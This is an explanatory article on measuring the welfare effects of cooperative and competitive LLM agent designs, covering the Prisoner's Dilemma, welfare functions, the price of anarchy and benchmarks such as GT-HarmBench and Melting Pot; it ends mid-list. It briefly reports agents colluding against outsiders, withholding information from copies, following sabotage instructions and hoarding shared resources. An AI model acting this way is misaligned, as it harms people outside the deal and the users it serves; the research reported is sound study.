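# Measuring the welfare effects of cooperative and competitive AI designs

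## What makes an AI design cooperative or competitive, and why is that different from welfare?

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when someone lets it take actions towards a goal, such as negotiating a price, booking a table, buying supplies or writing code. LLM agents act for people, and they increasingly meet agents that act for other people. A developer can build an agent that pursues only its own user's goal, or one that also gives some weight to other people's goals. The owner of the platform where the agents meet can also leave selfish agents unchanged and set rules under which they do better by working together. Researchers in computer science and game theory try to find out which of these designs leaves people better off.

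That question is easy to confuse with the narrower one of which design makes agents cooperate most, but their answers differ surprisingly often. One small game covers most of the game theory needed to see why.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, at the same moment and only once. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that says how good the outcome is for that player. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of LLM agents, use these payoffs, with player 1's number first:

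| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Put another way, cooperating costs a player 1 and hands the other player 2.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 gets 1 more by defecting in both cases, so if it cares only about its own payoff, it will defect whatever it expects player 2 to do. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

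Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone rises from 2 to 3. But moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier when no such improvement remains. This is a weak standard, because the lopsided outcome 3, 0 also meets it. Any change that helps the exploited player lowers the other player's payoff.

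Better communication does not lead the players to cooperate, because both already know everything about the game and each gains by defecting whatever the other promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the game as a commitment problem. If one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other would prefer to cooperate.

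One dispute about the standard analysis matters more for AI than for people, because two LLM agents may be copies of the same model. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing its near-copy should cooperate even in a single round, because the copy will probably choose as it does. Others reply that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so the sums above still hold.

Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives an everyday example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everybody's assistant does it, nobody can get a table.

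### How far interests agree

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such games lie between two extremes. In common-interest games, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everybody's, as when two agents win or lose a prize as a team. Agents whose goals look identical may still not be in a common-interest game, for example if both want a prize that only one can have. In zero-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating.

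Pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the possible outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them will usually have a reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

Machine learning research nevertheless developed largely around zero-sum games. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, against 2% in economics. One good technical reason for this focus is that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. In a mixed-motive game, an agent has no such guarantee of doing well, because its payoff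 depends on which agents it plays with.

### Three things "cooperative" can mean

People call an AI design cooperative because of the agent's objective, the rules it works under, or how its developers divided up the work. A system can be cooperative in one of these respects and competitive in another.

**The objective.** An agent is prosocial if its objective gives positive weight to the payoffs of others. Suppose an agent in the table above values its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, the agent prefers to cooperate only if *w* is greater than ½. An agent with *w* = ⅓ is therefore prosocial by definition but still defects. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026)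 write such objectives as a mixture of a private payoff and a shared team payoff.

The competitive counterpart is an agent with *w* = 0, which serves its own user and gives no weight to anyone else's payoff. An agent with a negative *w* is more competitive still, because it tries to do better than the others. At *w* = −1, each player maximizes only the difference between its own payoff and the other's, which makes the Prisoner's Dilemma a zero-sum game.

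A cooperation mechanism is a rule added to a game that can give self-interested agents a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compare four families: repeated play with the same partner, reputation that follows an agent from one partner to the next, a mediator to whom agents can delegate their choice, and contracts. Contracts are the easiest to check by hand. If both players sign an agreement that whoever defects pays the other 2, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection, where the two payments cancel. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, even though neither agent cares more about the other than before.

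The attraction for a platform's owner is practical. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents on an open platform may come from different companies and serve users with different goals, so nobody can assume they have all received the same moral instruction.

Competitive rules make one party's success depend on outdoing another, as in an auction, a tournament or a market where customers keep one system and drop the rest. A market can produce competitive behaviour that no developer asked for, because users and developers tend to copy and reuse whichever agents earn the most. In a bare Prisoner's Dilemma where a share *p* of the population cooperates and agents meet at random, a cooperator earns 2*p* on average and a defector earns 1 + 2*p*. Defectors always earn 1 more, so copying the top earners spreads defection, and the population's average payoff falls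 from 2 towards 1. Real customers may select for much better behaviour, depending on what they can observe and what they pay for.

Developers also call a system's architecture cooperative when several agents share one task and exchange information. Hao and colleagues cite MetaGPT and Chain-of-Agents. MetaGPT gives agents the roles of a software team (project manager, architect, developer). In Chain-of-Agents, worker agents each read a segment of a long text, and a manager agent combines their findings. The competitive counterparts are debate, in which agents argue opposing sides of a question, and competitive self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself.

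Competition in this architectural sense can be mild. Both debaters may be working for the same user, who wants a good answer and doesn't care which of them wins. Agents that share a task also don't necessarily share anything else, including information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested ten copies of one model working together for 20 rounds in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. Copies of GPT-5-mini submitted finished work efficiently but had a response rate of only 45%, which the paper interprets as withholding information from the others.

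Watching agents cooperate does not reveal which sort of design they have. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that an agent that gives up some of its own reward so that another agent gets more might value the other's success for its own sake, expect a favour in return, or think that the other will use the resources for a goal they share. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, such as whether the other agent will ever learn of the choice. If generosity disappears when nobody will find out, the agent was probably protecting its reputation. When a copy's reward is opposed to its own, an agent that helps its copies out of concern for the group should go on helping, while one that helped only because their goals coincided should stop. Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models change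 their behaviour dramatically with the framing of the task, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

### Where the research came from

Work on cooperation among artificial agents goes back decades, but the current research programme takes its name and much of its vocabulary from a 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues. They defined Cooperative AI as research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguished it from alignment, the effort to give an AI system the goals its user intends, which concerns one person and that person's machine. Cooperative AI deals with situations where several people's interests count, since even perfectly aligned agents can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma on behalf of their users.

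*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to GovAI's web page about the paper. The foundation is a charity that receives money from Macroscopic Ventures and funds research on the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". It warns that an agent that understands others well can also deceive them, and that an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat.

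In a 2025 report published by the foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by how closely the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same goal. The report includes a small experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5, now an old model, that shared the goal of letting emergency vehicles through. The experimenters trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while versions without this training failed in 2 of 40.

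Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* broadly, for any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive game, where the agents' goals differ but overlap. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is conflict in this sense, even though no fighting takes place. The outcome 3, 0 doesn't count as conflict because it is on the frontier, although the exploited player's user may be unhappy with it.

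*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, typically among some parties at the expense of others. The agents cause harm by working together successfully.

### Cooperation is behaviour, welfare is an outcome

Cooperation is something agents do, whereas welfare is how well things turn out for a group of people, which has to be specified. The concept of collusion makes sense only if cooperation and welfare are different. If the two players in the table are shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, both shops gain, but the table leaves out the customers who pay those prices.

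Cooperation can fail to produce welfare even when everyone is counted. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled a population of 50 players who play a Prisoner's Dilemma and tend to copy whoever has the higher payoff. In one version, some cooperators give up 1 point to punish each defector they meet. Harsher punishment usually produced more cooperation but a lower total payoff. For example, when a cooperator meets a defector in their game, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2, for a total of 1. If the cooperator then gives up 1 point to take 3 from the defector, the cooperator ends up with −2 and the defector with −1, for a total of −3. Rewarding cooperators led to less cooperation than punishment in most cases, but to higher total payoffs.

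In another version of the same model, an outside institution handed out the rewards. When the institution was inefficient, so that each unit it spent raised a cooperator's payoff by only 0.7, total payoff minus the institution's spending peaked with only about half the population cooperating. Raising cooperation further took more spending than it added in payoff. The model describes simple imitators, so it cannot predict what LLM agents will do, but it proves that the most cooperative arrangement need not be the best one.

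*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) follows this up with a mathematical analysis and again finds that the incentives that maximise cooperation differ from those that maximise welfare. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the analysis adds up payoffs only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. A strong reward that quickly makes everyone cooperate therefore also ends the count early. The 2024 model avoids this problem by averaging over the long run.

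Agents can also improve welfare without cooperating with each other. When two sellers undercut each other, each is defecting from the other's point of view, but their buyers pay less. According to Dafoe and colleagues, competition can benefit society by rewarding effort, bringing out private information and steering resources to where they are most useful. This is why teachers forbid students to share answers in an exam, even though sharing them would be cooperative.

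The same authors still expect more cooperative skill to be good for people on the whole, provided that the gains are large and widely spread. They reason that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition and harms outsiders only as a side effect, while improved skill at coercion tends to cancel out when everybody has it. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on the gains being widely spread, because most people are outsiders if only a few firms or users have the more skilful agents.

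Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean the degree to which a group of agents achieve their objectives, and say explicitly that they do not mean wellbeing. A payoff of 2 in a benchmark is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that matters to a person. If the agents' objectives are a poor match for what their users need, every agent can achieve its objective and leave its user no better off.

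## How is a group's welfare turned into a number?

A group's payoffs form a list with one number per person. To rank two designs, a researcher has to reduce each list to a single score, using a rule called a welfare function. Reasonable welfare functions can rank the same designs differently, so the choice of function can determine which design ranks first in an experiment.

### Sum, minimum and product

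Suppose that four people try three designs of agent and end up with these payoffs:

| Design | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Geometric mean | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 36 | **9** | 9 | **1** |
| B | 30, 8, 4, 2 | **44** | 2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 16, 12, 8, 6 | 42 | 6 | **9.8** | 0.8 |

*Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of the payoffs, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. B has the highest sum, 44. A point counts the same whoever receives it, so B's sum would not change if the first person had all the points and the other three had nothing.

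*Rawlsian welfare*, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the lowest payoff in the group, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). A ranks first by this measure. Payoffs above the lowest don't affect the score, so 9, 9, 9, 9 also ranks above 8, 100, 100, 100.

*Nash welfare*, named after John Nash, as is the equilibrium, is the product *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ. Researchers often take the *n*th root of the product, which is the geometric mean. This leaves the ranking unchanged and brings the score back to the scale of the payoffs. C scores highest, with a product of 16 × 12 × 8 × 6 = 9,216 and a fourth root of about 9.8. Nash welfare weighs changes in proportion to each person's payoff, so doubling the poorest person's payoff from 2 to 4 exactly makes up for halving the richest person's from 30 to 15. If anyone's payoff is zero, the product is zero, however well the others do.

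The three rules belong to one family. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of road tolls, uses a standard formula that adds up *x*^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ) over all the people, where *x* is a person's payoff and ρ (rho) is how strongly the planner dislikes inequality. At ρ = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At ρ = 1, where it would divide by zero, the sum of the logarithms replaces it and ranks outcomes exactly as the product does. As ρ approaches infinity, only the lowest payoff matters. For the designs above, B is best only if the planner hardly minds inequality, because C already ranks above it at ρ = 0.2. A overtakes C between ρ = 2 and ρ = 3.

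Each of these scores also depends on whose welfare is counted. Consumer surplus, which economists use to measure the damage done by cartels, is a utilitarian sum in money that counts only the buyers.

### Equality

The usual measure of equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced it to multi-agent learning as one of four "social outcome metrics". Their formula for *N* agents is

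*E* = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|) / (2*N* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ).

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. In design B, the six differences are 22, 26, 28, 4, 6 and 2, which add up to 88, or 176 when counted twice. Dividing 176 by 2 × 4 × 44 = 352 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5, so equality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Papers use different formulas for equality. If one agent has everything, the version above gives 1/*N*, so two agents with positive payoffs can never score below 0.5. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replace 2*N* with 2(*N* − 1), which makes the lowest possible score 0. By their formula, B scores 0.33 and C scores 0.73. Equality scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, especially when the groups are small.

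Equality also doesn't measure how much people have. A group with payoffs of 1, 1, 1, 1 gets a perfect equality score of 1, just like design A.

### Shared resources and conflict

When people draw on a common resource, a good result today may lead to a worse one next month. Perolat and colleagues studied this with a game in which agents collect apples for 1,000 steps. The more apples remain in an area, the faster new ones grow, and nothing grows back where none are left. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. They measured efficiency (the group's total reward per step), equality, sustainability and peace.

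*Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. If the agents harvest evenly through a 1,000-step episode, it is about 500. If they strip the map of apples at an even rate over the first 200 steps, it is about 100. It does not depend on how much the agents eat, so a group that ate a single apple at the end would score close to 1,000.

*Peace* is the average number of agents in play during an episode. It equals the number of agents, *N*, minus the total steps agents spend removed from the game divided by the length of the episode. If twelve agents never shoot each other, their score is 12.

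Perolat and colleagues found that peace and efficiency can move in opposite directions. Their agents, which each learned by trial and error to increase their own reward, began by wandering at random and collected plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes they had learned to harvest so fast that they ruined the resource, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. Then they learned to shoot each other. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, which made this the best phase of the run if judged by efficiency alone. The recovery happened because agents who had been shot were out of the game and could not eat apples.

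*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test for LLM agents, with a lake, a pasture and a river. In the lake version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month forever, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. The simulation lasts at most 12 months. *Survival time* is the number of months before the collapse, and *survival rate* is the share of runs that last all 12. *Over-use* is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable amount. *Efficiency* is the total catch divided by the 600 tons that a careful group could have taken.

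These measures need each other. Agents that never fish survive all 12 months and catch nothing. Over-use counts catches without regard to their size, and one huge catch can empty a lake. Groups of Llama-3-8B destroyed every resource in the first month with an over-use of 20%, while groups of Claude-3 Opus had an over-use of 21% and lasted 6.9 months on average. (Both are models from 2024.)

Equality was the least informative number in this test. Copies of Claude-3 Haiku ruined the resource in the first month of every run and collected a sixth of the possible total, yet their equality was 91%. Copies of GPT-4o lasted 9.3 months, collected more than three times as much, and scored 94.4%. Equality fell to 71.7% when Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to the GPT-4o groups. The measure therefore detects unfair shares well enough, but it cannot distinguish a group whose members all did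 well from one whose members all did badly.

### The price of anarchy

Unlike the measures so far, which score a single outcome, the price of anarchy scores a whole game, so a platform's owner can use it to judge a set of rules before anyone plays by them. It is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, the highest sum is 4 and the only equilibrium has a sum of 2, so the price of anarchy is 2. A value of 1 would mean that selfish behaviour does not reduce the group's welfare.

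*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009; conference version 1999) measures how much a computer network loses because its users act selfishly. Suppose that two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If both choose by tossing a coin, neither can gain by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time they pick different links and the busier link carries 1 unit, and half the time they pick the same link and it carries 2. The busier link carries 1.5 units on average, whereas a central authority could keep it at 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 3/2 (with costs, the equilibrium value is the numerator), and the paper proves that the ratio for two identical links never exceeds this, however many users there are.

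Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou judged the network by its busiest link, which is closer to Rawlsian welfare than to a sum. This choice affects how inefficient the equilibrium appears. With many identical links, each user's expected delay at equilibrium is less than twice the optimum, but the expected load on the busiest link, relative to the optimum, grows without limit as the number of links increases.

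A related measure, the *price of stability*, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes it as the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator can choose the equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose between two technical standards. They get 5 each if both choose the good standard, 1 each if both choose the bad one, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matches are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 5 but the price of stability is 1. The platform's owner could solve this problem just by recommending the good standard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both measures are 2, and a recommendation would not help.

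*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) works out the price of anarchy for markets in which AI agents bid for tasks. It starts from a theorem that every equilibrium of an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63.2%) of the best possible welfare. Welfare here is the bidders' gains plus the auctioneer's revenue. The payment cancels out, leaving only the value of the item to the winner. An auction in which the platform takes nearly all the gains can therefore score as well as one in which the users keep them.

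The 63.2% guarantee holds even for the worst possible distribution of values, and according to the paper, agent markets often have features that raise welfare well above it. Other games have no such guarantee. *Cities at Play* (2026) describes a city where everyone ends up in the same neighbourhood, with a total welfare of 2δ, although the best arrangement would yield 1 + δ. If δ is 0.01, the price of anarchy is about 50, and it rises without limit as δ approaches zero.

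Agents may also never reach the worst equilibrium, which makes the price of anarchy a poor forecast of welfare, though still a useful guarantee. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly switch to whatever is best for them given what the others are doing. They tended to do better than the price of anarchy predicts, and better than an equilibrium picked at random, even when they could not see everyone else's actions.

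### Units and zero points

Adding 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't change anyone's behaviour, because defecting still brings each player 1 more than cooperating. But it lowers the price of anarchy from 4/2 = 2 to 24/22, or about 1.09. Subtracting 1 from every payoff instead makes mutual defection worth 0 and the price of anarchy infinite.

Shilov and colleagues show how easily this happens with traffic. If all drivers use the same access road before choosing between two routes, lengthening that road adds the same delay to every trip and doesn't affect which route drivers choose. But it makes the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum look smaller as a ratio. They propose measuring how much each traveller saves compared with the cost at which that person would give up the trip, so that the access road cancels out. This requires knowing or estimating that cost for every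 traveller, which is difficult.

Different people's payoffs may not even be comparable. People's choices show which outcomes they prefer, and their choices between gambles can show how strongly, but neither establishes that 5 points for one person are worth the same as 5 points for another. If a researcher had recorded the third person's payoffs in units half the size, those payoffs would all double, and the sums for A, B and C would become 45, 48 and 50. C would then replace B as the utilitarian choice, although nobody's situation had changed. This particular change would not affect the ranking by Nash welfare, because all three products would double.

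Shilov and colleagues use social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to select welfare functions according to which comparisons between people's welfare one is prepared to make. If people's units and zero points both differ, only Nash welfare gives a stable ranking, provided that each person's gains are measured from their own fallback. If everyone shares a unit, such as money, but not a zero point, any function in the ρ family can be used. When Shilov and colleagues applied different welfare functions to Zurich's road network, the same tolls received substantially different efficiency ratings.

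Money is the most common shared unit. Amounts of money are easy to add, but an extra ten dollars usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Shilov and colleagues also point out that comfort, crowding and a feeling of safety are hard to price.

A weakness of Nash welfare is that its ranking depends on where the researcher sets the zero point, and any of the three designs can rank first. Measured from 0, design C does. If each of the four people could have had 5 points without any agent, and the researcher counts only gains beyond that, A's gains are 4, 4, 4, 4, with a product of 256, while C's are 11, 7, 3, 1, with a product of 231, so A ranks first. If each person instead already owned 100 points, and the researcher counts total wealth, B ranks first, with a product of about 148.9 million compared with about 148.7 million for C.

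Negative gains make the problem worse. With the zero at 5, the gains in design B are 25, 3, −1 and −3. Their product is 225 because two negatives make a positive, so B appears nearly as good as C even though it leaves two people worse off than they would be with no agent. The most defensible zero point is usually what each person would have had without the agent, but the researcher then needs a separate rule for anyone who falls below it.

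### When the welfare functions agree

These disagreements hardly mattered in one large benchmark. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories and to assign payoffs from −10 to 10. Each story gives two parties two options each. For example, rival defence ministers must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The stories follow six standard games, all of them symmetric, meaning that both players face the same problem. A single model advises both sides, and the researchers check whether the resulting pair of choices gives the highest possible welfare.

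Fifteen models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases on average. The figure was 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 80% in simple coordination problems. Claude 4.5 Opus did best with 87%, and Qwen3 30B did worst with 33%.

The sum, the minimum and the Nash product agreed on the best outcome in 90% of the scenarios, and all the exceptions were games of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst result for both. Suppose the drivers get 2 each if both swerve, 4 and 0 if only one does, and −10 each in a crash. The sum, or utilitarian welfare, is 4 whether one driver swerves or both do. The minimum is higher when both swerve, at 2 rather than 0. Nash welfare is also higher when both swerve. Cobben and colleagues calculate it by multiplying how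 far each player's payoff is above their lowest possible payoff, which here gives 12 × 12 = 144 if both swerve and 14 × 10 = 140 if only one does. The exceptions were the 33% of the 379 Chicken scenarios in which the sums tied in this way, and another 6.1% in which the unequal outcome had the higher sum.

Cobben and colleagues conclude that they can safely report utilitarian results alone. This is reasonable for their benchmark, but the welfare functions agree largely because of the kind of games it contains. In four of the six, there is always a coordinated outcome that gives both players more than any failure to coordinate, so any sensible welfare function will prefer it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, mutual cooperation always has the highest sum and, because the game is symmetric, splits it about equally. An equal split of the highest sum also has the highest minimum, since the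 smaller of two payoffs can't exceed half their total, and it has the highest product for a similar reason.

Designs A, B and C were hard to rank because the equal design had the lowest sum. This can easily happen when one party has more power or information than the other, or when there are more than two parties. Cobben and colleagues left such cases out to separate strategy from differences in role, and they acknowledge that some real settings, such as human oversight of AI, are not symmetric. They expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas. The models may well behave the same way in those versions, but there is no reason to expect the welfare functions to still agree. Symmetry also gives both players a common scale, because each could have been in the other's place, which is not true of a patient and an insurance company.

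Because a language model generated the payoffs, Cobben and colleagues checked how much the exact numbers mattered. They redrew the payoffs 1,000 times, keeping the order of the outcomes the same and, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping mutual cooperation as the outcome with the highest total payoff. The utilitarian optimum changed in 67% of the redraws for Chicken and in none for the other games. The models' average score fell by 8 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how often any of them does the right thing.

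The wording of the scenarios had a large effect too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding the numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of best outcomes by 10.6 points. When given only the numbers, the models played the selfish equilibrium in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Describing a trusted mediator in the prompt improved results by 31 points across all the games, but describing messages or contracts made results worse in Chicken. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

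### What rescaling and averaging hide

GT-HarmBench counts each scenario as a success or a failure. A failure in a story about marketing counts as much as a failure in a story about war, and narrowly missing the best outcome counts the same as causing a catastrophe. Scores that are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in every situation also give low and high stakes equal weight. Suppose an agent gets the best result in nine tasks worth 10 points each and the worst result in a tenth task worth 10,000. Its average rescaled score is 0.9, although it has earned less than 1% of the available points.

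Rescaling each person's payoffs separately can change which design ranks first. If each person's best payoff among the three designs is set to 1 and their worst to 0, the sums for A, B and C are 2.25, 1 and about 2.7. B falls from first place to last because the first person's gain of 21 points now counts no more than the second person's gain of 4.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, combine several measures into one score. Their "Societal Stability Score" for small societies of LLM agents is 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, with negative results set to 0. A peaceful society that finishes all its work but has no survivors scores 0.5, the same as a peaceful society in which everyone survives and 40% of the work gets done, though few people would call these outcomes equally good.

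In practice, the score measured mostly productivity. The simulation eliminates four of the six agents, so survival was 33% under three of the four sets of rules that Kumar and colleagues compared. Those three scored 0.249, 0.332 and 0.556, and nearly all of the difference came from productivity, which was 30%, 51% and 91%. The fourth set included instructions to sabotage opponents. Its raw score of about −0.07 was raised to 0, so an even more destructive society would also have scored 0. This analysis is possible because the paper also reports the components separately.

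Averaging a group's score over many episodes can hide that the same agents always do the unpleasant work. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a game called Escape Room that illustrates the problem. With five agents, three have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the two at the door can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17 per episode. If the agents take turns, each earns 3.4 per episode on average, but if the roles are fixed, two agents always earn 10 and the other three always lose 1. In both cases, every episode has a total of 17 and a minimum of −1, so averaging these scores over episodes can't distinguish turn-taking from fixed roles.

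Mohamed and colleagues therefore average each agent's payoffs over many episodes before calculating the group's welfare. The minimum is 3.4 when agents take turns and −1 when their roles are fixed. Their version of Nash welfare adds 5 points to everyone's payoff in this game to avoid negative numbers. It comes to about 8.4 with turns and 7.0 with fixed roles.

Mohamed and colleagues report the total, the lowest payoff and Nash welfare side by side, and add sustainability for a game in which apples can run out. Reporting several measures was useful in Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The most productive five-agent group collected 1,530 apples, or about 300 per agent, but its poorest agent got nothing and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Its Nash welfare was only 70, and would have been 0 if they had not added 1 to each payoff before multiplying.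 Another group shared the work and collected about 12% fewer apples, but its Nash welfare was 270. A developer choosing between training methods would have picked a different one by total output than by Nash welfare.

For Clean Up, Wei and colleagues report total output and equality of payoffs, but also the amount of cleaning and how evenly the agents share it, using the same formula as for equality. Pairs of selfish agents scored 0 for sharing the cleaning because one agent did all of it. In a second game, where the agents only had to avoid eating the apples too fast, the selfish pair had an almost perfect equality of 0.99 but collected only 0.49 apples per step. A pair trained to care about each other's payoffs and about fairness collected 0.72 apples per step, with a slightly lower equality of 0.96.

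## How do researchers test one design against another?

Suppose a company has two versions of a booking assistant, a selfish one and one that gives some weight to other people's goals, and wants to know which leaves people better off. One run of each isn't enough, because the results also depend on the task, the other agents, the computing budget and luck. A fair comparison holds these constant or averages over them, so that only the design can explain a difference.

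### A fair comparison, step by step

Researchers first give both designs the same task, rules and information. They also set the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes, because an agent that can think for ten times as long may do better for that reason alone.

The experimenters then vary one feature of the design. In *M3-BENCH*, for example, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the same games with and without free conversation between the players, so any systematic difference comes from the messages. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues varied the rules of the game instead of the agent.

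Next they choose the surrounding population (the other agents or people that the tested agent will meet). This choice can reverse the result, as the next part shows.

Researchers also repeat the test with different random seeds. An LLM picks its words partly at random, and a seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Suppose two designs are equally good, and a shared resource collapses in half of all runs under each. If each design is run only once, there is a 50% chance that the resource collapses under one and survives under the other, which could be mistaken for a real difference between the designs. Xie and colleagues ran 50 games for every pairing of agents in each condition. By about 30 games, the standard error of behavioural rates, such as how often an agent cooperates, had fallen below one percentage point. Agents in the same run influence each other, so a simulated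 town of ten agents is closer to one observation than to ten.

Finally, the experimenters score the results with measures they chose in advance, because anyone who picks a measure after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that favours the design they like.

### Self-play, cross-play and unfamiliar partners

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself. Two prosocial agents that care enough about each other to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma earn 2 each, while two selfish agents earn 1 each, so the prosocial design scores higher in self-play.

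In cross-play, where different agents meet, the prosocial agent earns 0 and the selfish one earns 3. If the experimenters count only the tested agent's own payoff, the selfish design looks better, because it earns 1 more against either kind of partner. If they add both payoffs together, the prosocial design looks better, again with either partner, because replacing a selfish agent with a prosocial one lowers its own user's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 2.

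An agent's payoff can depend more on its partner than on its own design. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. With the payoffs used here, an agent that always cooperates would earn an average of 0.03 points per round against a partner with the lowest rate and 1.43 against one with the highest. This 1.4-point difference is larger than the 1 point the agent could gain by changing its own choice.

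Cross-play is a weak test if the agents trained together or their developers tuned them for each other. A harder test uses unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a test suite from the AI company DeepMind built around this harder test. The agents, which were not LLMs, learned to play small video games by trial and error. The researchers then tested them with partners they had not encountered in training.

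Melting Pot separates the *substrate* (the map and the rules) from the *background population* (the unfamiliar partners), and calls a combination of the two a *scenario*. It has 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. Developers can train their agents on a substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a maker of self-driving cars, who doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in three modes:

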